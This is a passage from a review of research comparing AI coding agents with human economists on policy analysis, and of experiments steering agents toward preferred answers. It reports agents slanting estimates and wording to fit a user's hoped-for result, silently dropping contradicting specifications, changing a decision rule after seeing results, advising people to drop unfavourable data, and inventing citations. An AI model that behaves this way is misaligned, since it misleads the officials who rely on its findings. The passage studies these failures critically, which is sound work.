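The instructions may also have encouraged copying, because they told the agents that these five papers had received the highest ratings and then asked for another revision. No group of agents read low-rated or randomly chosen papers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents deferred to the ratings or would have copied any papers they were given. Either habit would matter if agents consult earlier automated papers before writing new ones. A few early papers could set the method for a whole topic, and agreement among later papers would then provide little independent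 evidence.

### GPT against the 164 teams

Huang and colleagues could compare agents with people more directly, because they had the original trades and used all six original hypotheses. They ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times. Under a confidentiality agreement with the exchange, they couldn't show the model the data, so the agent wrote code from a description of the data, and the code ran on the researchers' own computers. The agent revised its code only if the code crashed or left results missing.

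The table gives the estimated changes in per cent a year, with the GPT runs first and the human teams second.

| Feature of the market | Median | Width of middle half | Width of middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit per trade) | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
| Client share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
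| Realised spread on client trades | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

The middle 80% of estimates spanned a narrower range for the GPT runs than for the human teams on five of the six questions, but the middle half did so on only three. The GPT runs differed from the human teams mainly in producing fewer extreme estimates, though not on every question. On clients' use of market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at the best available price, a tenth of the runs produced estimates that the share of such orders was growing by 120% a year or more, which could not continue for long because a share cannot exceed 100%.

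Huang and colleagues also recomputed every result with standard code, keeping only each analyst's main choices. The extreme GPT estimates on market orders disappeared, which suggests they came from mistakes in the agent's code or in how it reported results, rather than from an unusual choice of method.

The recomputation also shows how few methods the agent used. All 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend, which only about 36% of the human teams did. None removed or capped outliers, although about a third of the teams did, and hardly any sampled the data daily. Part of this may be due to the set-up, since a model that can't look at the data has little reason to clean them. About 15% of Gao and Xiao's agents, which could look, did treat outliers. But those agents also all fitted trend lines, and none averaged percentage changes as most of the human teams had. (Their instructions asked for an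 average change per year, which may have nudged them towards a trend line.)

The shared choices reversed the answer on market efficiency. In the recomputed results, the median GPT run showed a rise of 3.5% a year, while the median human team showed a fall of 4.8%. At least three-quarters of the GPT runs gave positive estimates, and at least three-quarters of the human teams gave negative ones. Someone who read only the GPT reports would have seen most of them agree on a conclusion that most of the experts' methods contradicted.

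In this case, most agents may have been closer to the truth than the human teams. The largest part of the gap comes from the human teams' habit of averaging percentage changes, and Huang and colleagues note that avoiding this with daily data removes a bias. They call any departure from what the human teams did an "AI error", but take no position on which side is right. They also checked whether weak human teams explained the gap. The best teams' medians were close to the full group's, but only eight teams met all the quality criteria, so this check is not very informative.

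### Agents and economists on an immigration programme

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, gave agents and researchers a task closer to public policy than analysing stock market data. They had to estimate how eligibility for DACA affected full-time work. DACA is a US programme that gives some people who arrived as children without legal status temporary permission to stay and work.

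RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), an account by a provider of assessment software, reports that three AI systems and 146 human teams worked through three versions of the task. The first left almost every decision to the analyst, the second prescribed a research design, and the third also supplied a cleaned dataset and a tightly specified framework. The AI systems were Codex with GPT-5.4, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

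According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the AI systems and the humans generally obtained similar median estimates. Estimates varied substantially between runs of the same model, but the distributions of human estimates had wider tails. RM Compare adds that repeated runs of one model could produce both positive and negative estimates of the effect, and that the agents' estimates converged once the framework was fixed.

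This is the most encouraging of the comparisons for anyone hoping to use automated policy evaluations. It suggests that agents and economists typically give similar answers, and that a ministry commissioning one study would be less likely to get an extreme answer from an agent than from an economist. The ministry would still risk getting an unrepresentative answer if it relied on a single run.

Grundl also asked three AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rank the submissions in 300 groups of four, each containing one human submission and one from each AI system. All three models ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first on average and the human researchers last. The models were not simply favouring their own submissions, because Gemini had none and Opus ranked both Codex systems above the Opus submissions. But language models might favour the way language models write and document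 an analysis. No human panel judged the same submissions, so the ranking is much weaker evidence than the similarity of the estimates.

### Newer models

All of these comparisons used models that companies have since replaced. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), also circulated as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, tested somewhat newer ones, using Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both systems had to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the same task on which 73 human teams had disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Each system ran 20 times with neutral instructions, and the researchers compared the runs with 20 randomly chosen teams from the original 73.

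The results suggest that agents don't always explore less than people. The average Claude Code run produced 53 estimates, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. A typical pair of Claude Code analyses shared about 45% of their choices, the same as a typical human pair, while a typical Codex pair shared 70%. The agents' conclusions were also similar to those of the human teams. In two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs, the conclusion was that the evidence supported the hypothesis, and eight of the 72 human teams concluded the same.

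Despite that agreement, the two systems' analyses resembled each other more than either resembled the human ones. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, but only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs did. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both systems' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. Buying studies from two AI vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that the results will be independent.

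By default, Claude Code put the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving into the same regression. None of the 342 human analyses in the sample did this as their main approach, and Codex, like the humans, usually kept the two measures separate. Including both isolates the effect of each with the other held constant, but the measures are closely related, which can make their separate effects hard to estimate.

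The agents could search the web, where the original study and the 73 teams' results are available. Some of their agreement with the human teams may come from reading about those results.

Newer models, agents that could inspect the data, or a different question could explain why this result differs from Huang and colleagues' narrower one. Gao and Xiao later used even newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, in a method for checking published papers, but they repeated their 150-agent experiment only with the older Codex models. It is still unknown whether the newest agents disagree less or only disagree about different things.

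### Agreement is not accuracy

An official who will read only one study benefits when extreme estimates are rarer, but less than the raw comparison suggests, because extreme errors are easy to spot. A referee or colleague would probably catch a growth rate of 74,000% a year before it reached a minister. A moderate mistake that every agent makes is harder to notice, because the estimates are plausible and each new report appears to confirm the last.

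Close agreement among twenty studies by AI agents can therefore mislead an official who reads them. If the agents share a mistake, the formula for correlated errors implies that the later reports add little. Human teams can share mistakes too, as the popularity of averaging percentage changes shows. But a wider range of methods makes an unusual but correct analysis more likely to appear, and gives readers a reason to ask why the answers differ.

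These experiments also leave out an important part of automated research, because the researchers chose the question and supplied the data. The agents never had to decide which policy to study, which outcome to look at or which finding deserved a paper. Results could vary much more when an agent makes all those choices itself. Unlike some of the research that reaches governments, the human teams' reports had not been through journal review or years of criticism.

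Matching the median estimate of 146 teams shows that an agent does what economists do, but the economists could all be wrong, because nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work. Testing accuracy requires a case where the answer is known. Chou and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, used simulated datasets, in which the true effect is set in advance. The agent's 95% confidence intervals contained that effect in about 95% of the datasets, as they should. However, this agent followed a prescribed statistical workflow, so the result is weak evidence about agents that choose their own methods. Simulations can also include every variable needed for a fair comparison, which policy data seldom do.

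Chou and colleagues have since added a test using real data from a well-known study of a US job training programme. A randomised experiment in that study found that training raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average, which is a firmer benchmark for an agent's estimate than other analysts' opinions.

When the correct answer is known, researchers can also distinguish code that fails from code that runs but gives the wrong number. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 40 tasks. The models succeeded 79% of the time when they could only write code and 97% of the time when they could also run and revise it, though the second approach cost three to five times as much. The extra attempts removed most of the failures but only some of the wrong estimates, presumably because a crash produces an error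 message and a wrong coefficient does not.

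## Experiments on steering AI analysts towards a preferred answer

Most comparisons between agents and human researchers used neutral instructions. But people who commission policy research often hope for a particular answer, and they can convey that hope through the instructions, the background reading or a passing remark. Several groups have tested how this affects agents by telling them what to believe, what earlier studies found, or which result the user would like.

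### How a preference enters an analysis

Suppose two AI agents study the US minimum wage increases of 2007, one for a campaign that wants a higher wage and one for a restaurant association that opposes it. Both start with a specification in which teenage employment falls by 2.77%. Because this result hurts the campaign's case, its agent looks for problems, finds that teenage employment was already falling in the affected states, and concentrates on specifications that account for the earlier trend. The association's agent accepts the result and then adjusts for differences in population and poverty, which makes the estimated job losses larger. Each agent has a good reason for every specification it tries, but they end up with different sets of results.

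Each agent then picks one result to report, and even two agents with the same set of results could pick differently. Agents can also word the same result differently. If the estimate is a 2% fall in employment, give or take three percentage points, one agent might report "no clear evidence of job losses" and another "signs of job losses".

Readers can catch slanted wording by comparing it with the estimate, but they can detect a slanted search for results, or a slanted choice among them, only if someone has kept the results that the report leaves out.

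### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question, had them analyse the same data, and logged every model the agents fitted. One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, a question on which 73 human teams had disagreed. Some agents played a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. Others played a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought immigration can strengthen social solidarity. Both sets of instructions ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

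The agents ran on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten statistical models, varying, for example, the outcome, the countries included and the control variables, and then used the results to plan the next ten. After 100 models, it chose one as its main finding. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the 40 agents on the immigration question, 20 for each belief, cost less than $70.

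Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that immigration lowers it. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among 42 human teams with a stated position on immigration, the gap was 2.8 points, so the one-paragraph personas produced a gap 72% as large.

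The agents differed even more in the statistical significance of their results, which is usually measured by the Z-statistic. This is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant. The average gap between the two sides was 5.7 among agents, wide enough to separate a significant negative finding from a significant positive one, and only 0.6 among the human teams.

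Similar splits appeared on the other three questions, which were about coffee and health, gut bacteria and body weight, and social media and teenagers' mental health. For the social media question, agents with a persona that believed social media was harmful reported larger effects than agents with a sceptical persona. Several governments want to restrict children's use of social media.

Miao and colleagues also ran the immigration experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still disagreed in the expected directions, by 0.8 points, which was 40% of the gap with the real data. Apparently, chance patterns in the shuffled data were enough for each side to produce a finding. The gap was larger with the real data probably because it contained more patterns that both sides could use.

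#### Where the gap came from

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. The gap between them grew in later rounds because agents used what they had already found to decide what to try next, and it widened again when each agent chose its main finding. Both the search and the choice contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

In one case from the logs, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration persona described it as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration persona wrote that the regression probably mixed up the effect of immigration with other differences between countries, and decided to control for those differences. A good referee might have made the same objection. However, across all the agents' models, adding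 that control made a negative conclusion slightly more likely, so the objection alone would not usually have produced the answer that fitted the pro-immigration persona.

The choice of immigration measure mattered more. An analyst can measure the stock of immigrants living in a country or the flow of new arrivals. After allowing for other choices, using the stock cut the odds of a positive conclusion by almost 90%, while using the flow multiplied them by about five. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had roughly twice the odds of using the flow. Both measures are reasonable, but they suit different questions, and a headline about "the effect of immigration" would not show which question the agent had answered.

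Of the 4,392 models that passed a methodological review, including some by agents with no stated belief, 71% gave a negative estimate. A reader who saw only a report with a positive estimate could not know that most defensible analyses gave a negative one. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is within a collection of analyses like this one.

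#### What the reviewers approved

An AI agent first checked each of the 160 final analyses on the four questions and repaired any faulty statistical inference. A separate reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, then judged whether any remaining error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 analyses, or 86%, and the gaps between personas were calculated from those 137 alone. Its pass rates did not differ significantly between analyses that started from opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also assessed a sample of 40 analyses, with three people judging each one. They did not know that an AI agent had done the work or which belief it had started from. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

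The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, much like the description in a published paper, but not the other 99 models. They were told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently. They agreed only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 78% is therefore weak evidence of how many findings were true. It does suggest that a conscientious referee who reads one report at a time would approve most of these analyses, including ones that contradict each other.

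### A belief that changed the methods but not the answer

Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same question with data from the same survey programme and got a very different result. They told agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimated effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex, a negligible change and slightly away from the stated belief. With the belief in their instructions, 5 of 20 Claude Code runs concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis, compared with 2 of 20 without it. For Codex the numbers were 4 and 3. These differences could easily be due to chance. Beliefs had made more difference to human teams' estimates, which averaged −0.013 among the teams most opposed to immigration and −0.001 among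 teams in the middle.

The agents changed their methods, but the changes did not push the estimates in a consistent direction. The share of Claude Code's models that included Italy and Austria rose from 58% to 95%, and Codex used controls for fixed differences between countries and years much more often. These changes had little in common with the choices that separated human teams with different views.

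*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, another version of the study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, reproduces the instructions, which differ from those of Miao and colleagues in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration, and none stated |
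| Reminders of the belief | In every round | None after the opening |
| Planning | New plan after each round of results | Full plan before any analysis |
| Result compared | The one model each agent chose | The average of each run's models |
| Outcomes and measures | Chosen by the agent | All six outcomes, both stock and flow |
| Agents | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) |

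The planning rule is probably the most important difference between the two designs. Alizadeh and colleagues required their agents to write a plan before running anything, follow it as written and not tune the results. Under the other design, agents with opposite beliefs also got nearly identical results in the first round, before they had findings to react to. An agent that has to follow its original plan has little chance to change its analysis in response to what it finds.

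Comparing averages can also miss bias, because if an agent runs 50 models and slants only its choice of a favourite, the average of all 50 will not change. Giving two groups of agents opposite beliefs should also produce a larger gap than giving one group a belief and the other none. Alizadeh's agents were also told in their instructions that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have counteracted the stated belief.

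Other differences between the two studies explain less. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they prescribed the outcome and the immigration measure, and again when they replaced Claude Code with Codex. Neither the freedom to choose a measure nor the brand of agent can therefore be the whole explanation. Newer models may be harder to sway with a stated belief. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so this ranking of explanations is a judgement.

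If the planning rule protected the estimates, a ministry could easily copy it by asking for a dated plan with any automated study. The rule would not stop a sponsor from running the study repeatedly and publishing only the run it prefers. With neutral instructions, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. At that rate, a sponsor who wanted that conclusion would need about ten runs on average to get it, which would cost about $17 at the other experiment's price of $1.68 per run. The plan and analysis in the published run would still be honest.

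### What a reading list can do

Many people give an agent earlier papers to read, though few would tell it to adopt an ideology. In *Claude Code 45*, an issue of his newsletter, the economist Scott Cunningham (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 agents estimated the effect of the US minimum wage on employment. All the agents read a summary of a guide to difference-in-differences methods. A third also read a short note citing four papers that found job losses, another third read a note of equal length citing four papers that found no effect, and the rest read neither note.

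In the first wave, 150 agents had to use the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna, which compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that had not yet done so or never did. The notes made almost no difference to the estimates, whose distributions were statistically indistinguishable across the three groups. The agents also made many of the same decisions. Nearly all studied teenage employment, and none adjusted for other state characteristics.

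In the second wave, Cunningham let another 150 agents choose among three methods, including two-way fixed effects, an older regression method that controls for stable differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. The agents that had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and their estimates became more negative. The share of that group's estimates that were statistically significant rose from 3 of 49 in the first wave to almost half in the second. The other two groups hardly changed.

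The older method, two-way fixed effects, affected the results mainly through the further choices it allowed. It can give misleading results when states raise minimum wages at different times, but Cunningham applied both methods to the same states and years and got almost the same estimates. A rise in the federal minimum wage affects every state at once and leaves no untouched states for comparison, so agents using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method had to stay within the periods between federal increases. Two-way fixed effects doesn't have this limit, and the average period studied grew from 17.1 to 21.6 years. The older method can also use the minimum wage in dollars, instead of just recording whether a state raised it. More than two-thirds of the agents in the job-losses group switched to the dollar measure, and none in the other groups did.

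An analysis that measures the minimum wage in dollars estimates a different effect from one that records only whether it increased. A reader who saw only "the effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment" might not notice that the question had changed.

All 300 agents read a guide that warned about the older method, but the warning did not stop them from using it. A rule against the method worked, mostly because it also excluded choices that Cunningham had not set out to restrict. To get the same protection, a ministry would have to specify the period and the measure as well as the method, so it would need someone who knows that those choices matter.

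Cunningham doesn't know why only one of the notes had an effect. Perhaps the note about null effects made no difference because most first-wave estimates were already indistinguishable from zero. The result comes from one question, one dataset and one pair of notes, so the asymmetry may not hold for other topics.

### Asking for the answer outright

A user can also tell the model what the study is supposed to show. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this on simulated data about hospital mergers, into which they had built the right answer. After the mergers, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three hospital departments and did not change in three others, so the average rise across all six was about 4.2% by the end of the period. A sound but simple analysis that pooled all departments and months would find about 2%. Some prompts asked the model to determine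 whether hospitals raise prices after merging. Others said that the user wanted to show that they do, as a competition authority might, or that they do not, as a merging hospital group might.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI produced 1,080 responses, and another 1,080 after Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops. The models with the most accurate estimates under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted to see no effect. That request moved the average estimate much closer to zero for several leading models, including GPT-5.2, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

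Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model knows more defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what a user hopes to hear. Beforehand, it was just as plausible that more capable models would be harder to steer, since they might be better at ignoring irrelevant hints. Their evidence favours the pessimistic view for models of late 2025, but part of the drop may come from how they scored responses rather than from the models' calculations. They counted an estimate as zero when the response concluded that there was no effect, so a model that calculated a 2% rise and then dismissed it as insignificant would have contributed a zero to the average.

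Agents can also refuse to pursue a preferred result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which the two agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. They varied how they presented the research and how hard they pressed for statistical significance. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises the findings. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions and even when the user explicitly asked for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. Under some other framings, the agents complied and searched systematically for specifications with larger effects. How far they inflated the estimates depended on how many choices the research design left open.

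The refusals protect against careless users more than determined ones, who can keep rewording a request until it works. They may also depend on whether a request looks like misconduct. A demand for statistically significant results is a familiar warning sign, but a client could ordinarily say "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices." The studies also differed in their data and models, so the wording may not explain why only one found stable estimates.

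Steering's dependence on open choices fits Cunningham's result. An official who receives a study from an interested party should therefore be more suspicious of a design that leaves the analyst many choices than of a randomised trial with a fixed outcome measure, even if both reports look equally polished.

#### A case from business

These tests were staged, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes an agent in everyday use at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. The agent sometimes advised staff to drop unfavourable days from product experiments. Meta's engineers had designed it so that the language model decides which procedures to run and conventional software calculates every number in its reports.

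That design kept the calculations correct but could not stop people from choosing among correct numbers. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and occasionally these requests succeeded. In a four-week experiment on a change that has no effect, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the four weeks looks significant, and checking overlapping periods raises that chance further. The agent takes seconds to run a search that would once have taken an analyst hours.

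Meta now audits completed sessions for warning signs, including searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions proposed after the results are known, and experiments extended after someone has seen how they are going. Decisions to launch a product are supposed to rest on criteria fixed before the experiment began. The report shows that the problem occurs in real organisations, but it doesn't give figures for how often the agent gave bad advice or how many misleading results led to a launch. Government agencies use similar methods to test letters, forms and benefit rules, and staff who have championed a new scheme may be just as keen for favourable results.

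### Sound numbers, slanted conclusions

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a blunter instruction, which did change Claude Code's conclusions. They asked agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The number of Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but the estimates changed little. On average, the share of a run's statistical models with a significant negative effect rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the range of chance, and about 70% of the models still showed no significant effect in either direction. The instruction had little effect on Codex, with 5 of 20 runs supporting the hypothesis instead of 3.

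Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of the six outcomes. Under neutral instructions, 11 of the 20 plans included one, compared with 8 under the blunter instruction. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the blunter instruction, at least 10 reported support.

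Their counts also suggest that a decision rule alone is weak protection. Since 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Some of the rules were easier to satisfy, and a few agents set theirs aside. In one run, the agent adopted a new rule after the results were in, under which it was enough that 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction. A ministry that asks for a decision rule would therefore need to judge whether the rule is demanding and check that the agent followed it.

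An agent that obeys such an instruction is doing what the user asked, but its conclusion could mislead an official who doesn't know about the instruction. A conclusion that contradicts the agent's own estimates is easier to detect than a slanted search, because those estimates are usually in the same files. Human researchers don't always base their conclusions strictly on their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

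Agents also slanted their wording without being asked to. Cunningham asked his agents to interpret their results, then had another language model score how confidently each agent wrote that the minimum wage reduces or increases employment. Agents that had read about job losses wrote more confidently that it reduces employment, even in the first wave, where their estimates were similar to the other agents'. The reading list still affected the wording after restrictions on the method had removed most of its effect on the estimates.

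Officials can introduce a slant when they ask a model to explain someone else's study. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of statistical results and varied only the instructions for reporting on them, collecting 480 responses. An AI judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. When the results showed a real effect, 97% of the responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect if the instructions demanded brutal criticism, compared with none if the instructions were neutral.

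Those instructions told the model to look only for weaknesses, so its one-sided answers are not surprising. Even so, an official who asks for a harsh critique out of caution could wrongly conclude that a solid finding is unsound. This is the opposite of the usual worry about p-hacking, which is that people will trust unsound findings.

The model was also pressed for a positive reading of a summary describing a study too small to settle whether there was an effect. When told to build the strongest possible case that the findings were important, it misjudged the evidence in all 30 responses, mostly by presenting the result as reliable evidence of no effect. This error can be serious for a policy decision, because officials who are told that a scheme doesn't work may end it, when the uncertainty might have justified a larger trial.

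Instructions affected the model's interpretation much less when the data contained an obvious flaw. In one summary, an apparent effect disappeared after adjusting for the length of the responses in the study. The model interpreted this summary correctly in all 120 cases, whatever its instructions. Asking plainly for an honest assessment also worked fairly well. It produced no factual errors on three of the four summaries, and errors in 13% of responses on the study that was too small. Asking for honesty takes no extra work, but it can't reveal anything the summary leaves out.

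## Automated papers already being produced

Researchers chose the question and usually supplied the data in the experiments with AI analysts, but in projects already running, an agent also looks for a policy worth studying, finds the data and writes the whole paper. The best-documented collection of such papers comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, or APE, at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. The project had 264 papers in mid-February 2026 and had generated 1,000 by 13 April, about a dozen new papers a day.

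### From a short form to a finished paper

David Yanagizawa-Drott, the professor who launched Project APE, wants to evaluate policies that nobody has studied. *Project APE*, an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, quotes the project's estimate that researchers never rigorously evaluate "probably millions" of policies worldwide.

*An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes a system in which a person starts each paper by choosing a few settings, including the policy area, the statistical method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how adventurous the idea should be. Claude Code then generates research questions, and other models rank them. Claude Code downloads data that governments and survey organisations make available to computer programs, so nobody collects any by hand. If it can't get the data for a question, it is instructed to switch to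 another question and not to make up figures. It then writes the code, estimates the policy's effect and drafts the paper.

Other AI models then review the paper. *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's own methodology page, describes separate checks of the research design, the theory, the tables and figures, and the prose, followed by simulated referee reports and a revision. Eleven models from seven providers share the ranking, reviewing and auditing, and no model evaluates its own work. The project also scans the code for fabricated data and reruns it to check whether the results match the paper. A paper that fails these tests receives extra losses in the project's tournament, but the lab publishes everything, including failures.

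These checks target invented data and results that no code produced. For mistakes in code that runs, the project depends on its AI reviewers.

The project warns that its papers have not been peer reviewed and "should not be used for evidence-based policy making". But anyone can download the papers, and an official who reads a language model's summary of the evidence may not know that one of the studies came with this warning.

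### How the papers compare with published ones

In the tournament, a language model compares two papers without being told which one an AI system wrote. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours the paper it reads first. The human-written papers come from the *American Economic Review* and a leading policy journal. In spring 2026 the judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model. The lab chose it because Claude, which writes the AI papers, is made by a different company.

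In February the AI papers were winning 3.5% of their matches against human ones. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of Scott Cunningham's newsletter, gives figures between 4.7% and 7.6% from early March. The most detailed analysis comes from Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, who collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human papers on 13 April. The average Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, was 1263 for the AI papers and 1743 for the human ones. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that a paper beats one rated 480 points higher is

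1 / (1 + 10^(480/400)) ≈ 6%

which is consistent with the win rates from March.

The AI papers could be as good as the research officials normally read, even with only a 6% chance of beating papers from top journals. Most working papers and consultants' reports would probably also lose to an article in the *American Economic Review*. Zampa suggests comparing the AI papers with a wider range of human work, including unpublished and rejected papers. The ratings also reflect the models of early 2026, and newer ones might do better.

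The bigger problem is using Gemini as the judge, because some of the human papers, or earlier drafts of them, may have been in its training data, which could make them look more convincing to it. Gemini does not seem to favour AI writing consistently. AI models did rank the human submissions last in Grundl's study of the DACA immigration programme, but those were answers to a set task, not articles that had survived years of criticism. In February, Yanagizawa-Drott planned to have people evaluate the papers once there were 1,000, which would be a much better test.

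#### Better scores in crowded fields

Zampa wanted to know whether agents do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. He used a language model to turn each paper's abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. He then found the 100 abstracts most similar to each paper's and calculated

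literature support = average of exp((s − 1)/τ)

where *s* is the similarity between two abstracts, with a maximum of 1, and τ sets how quickly less similar abstracts stop counting. At his benchmark value of τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 only 0.05. A paper therefore gets a high score if many others are about nearly the same thing.

Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with an Elo rating 45 points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). A paper rated 45 points above its opponent wins about 56% of the time. Among human papers, the associated increase was 11 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

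Zampa favors the explanation that agents write better papers when they can follow patterns common in their training data. But the judge is also a language model, so it might rate papers higher just because their topics are familiar. If so, human papers on familiar topics should also score higher, and Zampa takes the weak relationship among them as evidence against this bias. But he had only 41 human papers, and the interval for them runs from −34 to 56 points, which includes the 45 points he found for AI papers. The difference between the two groups was significant with one scoring system but not with the other. It is fairly likely that AI papers in crowded fields score higher, but it is much less clear that they are better.

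### A false alarm about p-hacking

In March 2026 Cunningham used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the 651 APE papers that existed by then. He says in the opening of his post, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, that he was mainly interested in what the agents had learned about how economists present their findings. He also looked for signs of p-hacking.

A standard test for p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result counts as significant) uses t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A result counts as significant if its t-statistic is above about 2, so p-hacking produces unusually many values just above 2 and unusually few just below it. Cunningham found a spike at 2 and reported that the agents seemed to p-hack, but he withdrew the claim three days later after a question from a reader.

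The spike came from rounding, because Cunningham had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers in the papers' tables. An estimate of 0.0163 with a standard error of 0.0114 has a t-statistic of 1.4, but rounded to two decimal places, the numbers become 0.02 and 0.01, which give a t-statistic of exactly 2. An estimate of 0.024 with a standard error of 0.006 has a t-statistic of 4, but it also becomes 2 after rounding. When he removed the results that came out at exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no bunching.

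The corrected result is reassuring about one kind of p-hacking, the small adjustments that push a result just over the significance threshold. An agent that tried ten quite different specifications and kept the largest estimate could easily get a t-statistic of 3 or 4, which this test would not flag. The test also can't detect agents that drop a question when the answer is dull.

Looking for those practices requires a record of what each agent tried and abandoned. Claude Code saves a log of every session. Personal Learnings recounts that in Cunningham's minimum wage experiment, these logs showed agents quietly dropping specifications that contradicted the result they had been primed to expect. Referees who saw only the finished papers could not have noticed this. The APE agents were not primed in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that they did the same.

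### A theory for every result

*AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) shows that papers can be produced automatically in large numbers when the choice of question matters little. Novy-Marx and Velikov took more than 30,000 potential predictors of share returns from company accounts and kept the 96 that passed a demanding set of statistical tests. Language models then invented names for these signals, wrote introductions explaining why each one should work, and added references, some of them to papers that do not exist. The result was 288 complete papers, three for each signal.

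The three papers on each signal gave different theories for the same statistics, so those statistics could not be evidence for one theory over another. Researchers call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. Novy-Marx and Velikov did it openly to warn that language models could be used to do it on a large scale.

Explaining a surprising result is a normal part of research, and it does no harm if readers know that the explanation came second. The explanation can mislead readers if they take it for a prediction that came true. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 policies helped, and 64% of the reported successes were real. Suppose researchers instead test 1,000 policies that a good theory predicts will work, and half of them help. The same tests would then produce 400 real successes and 25 false ones, so 94% would be real.

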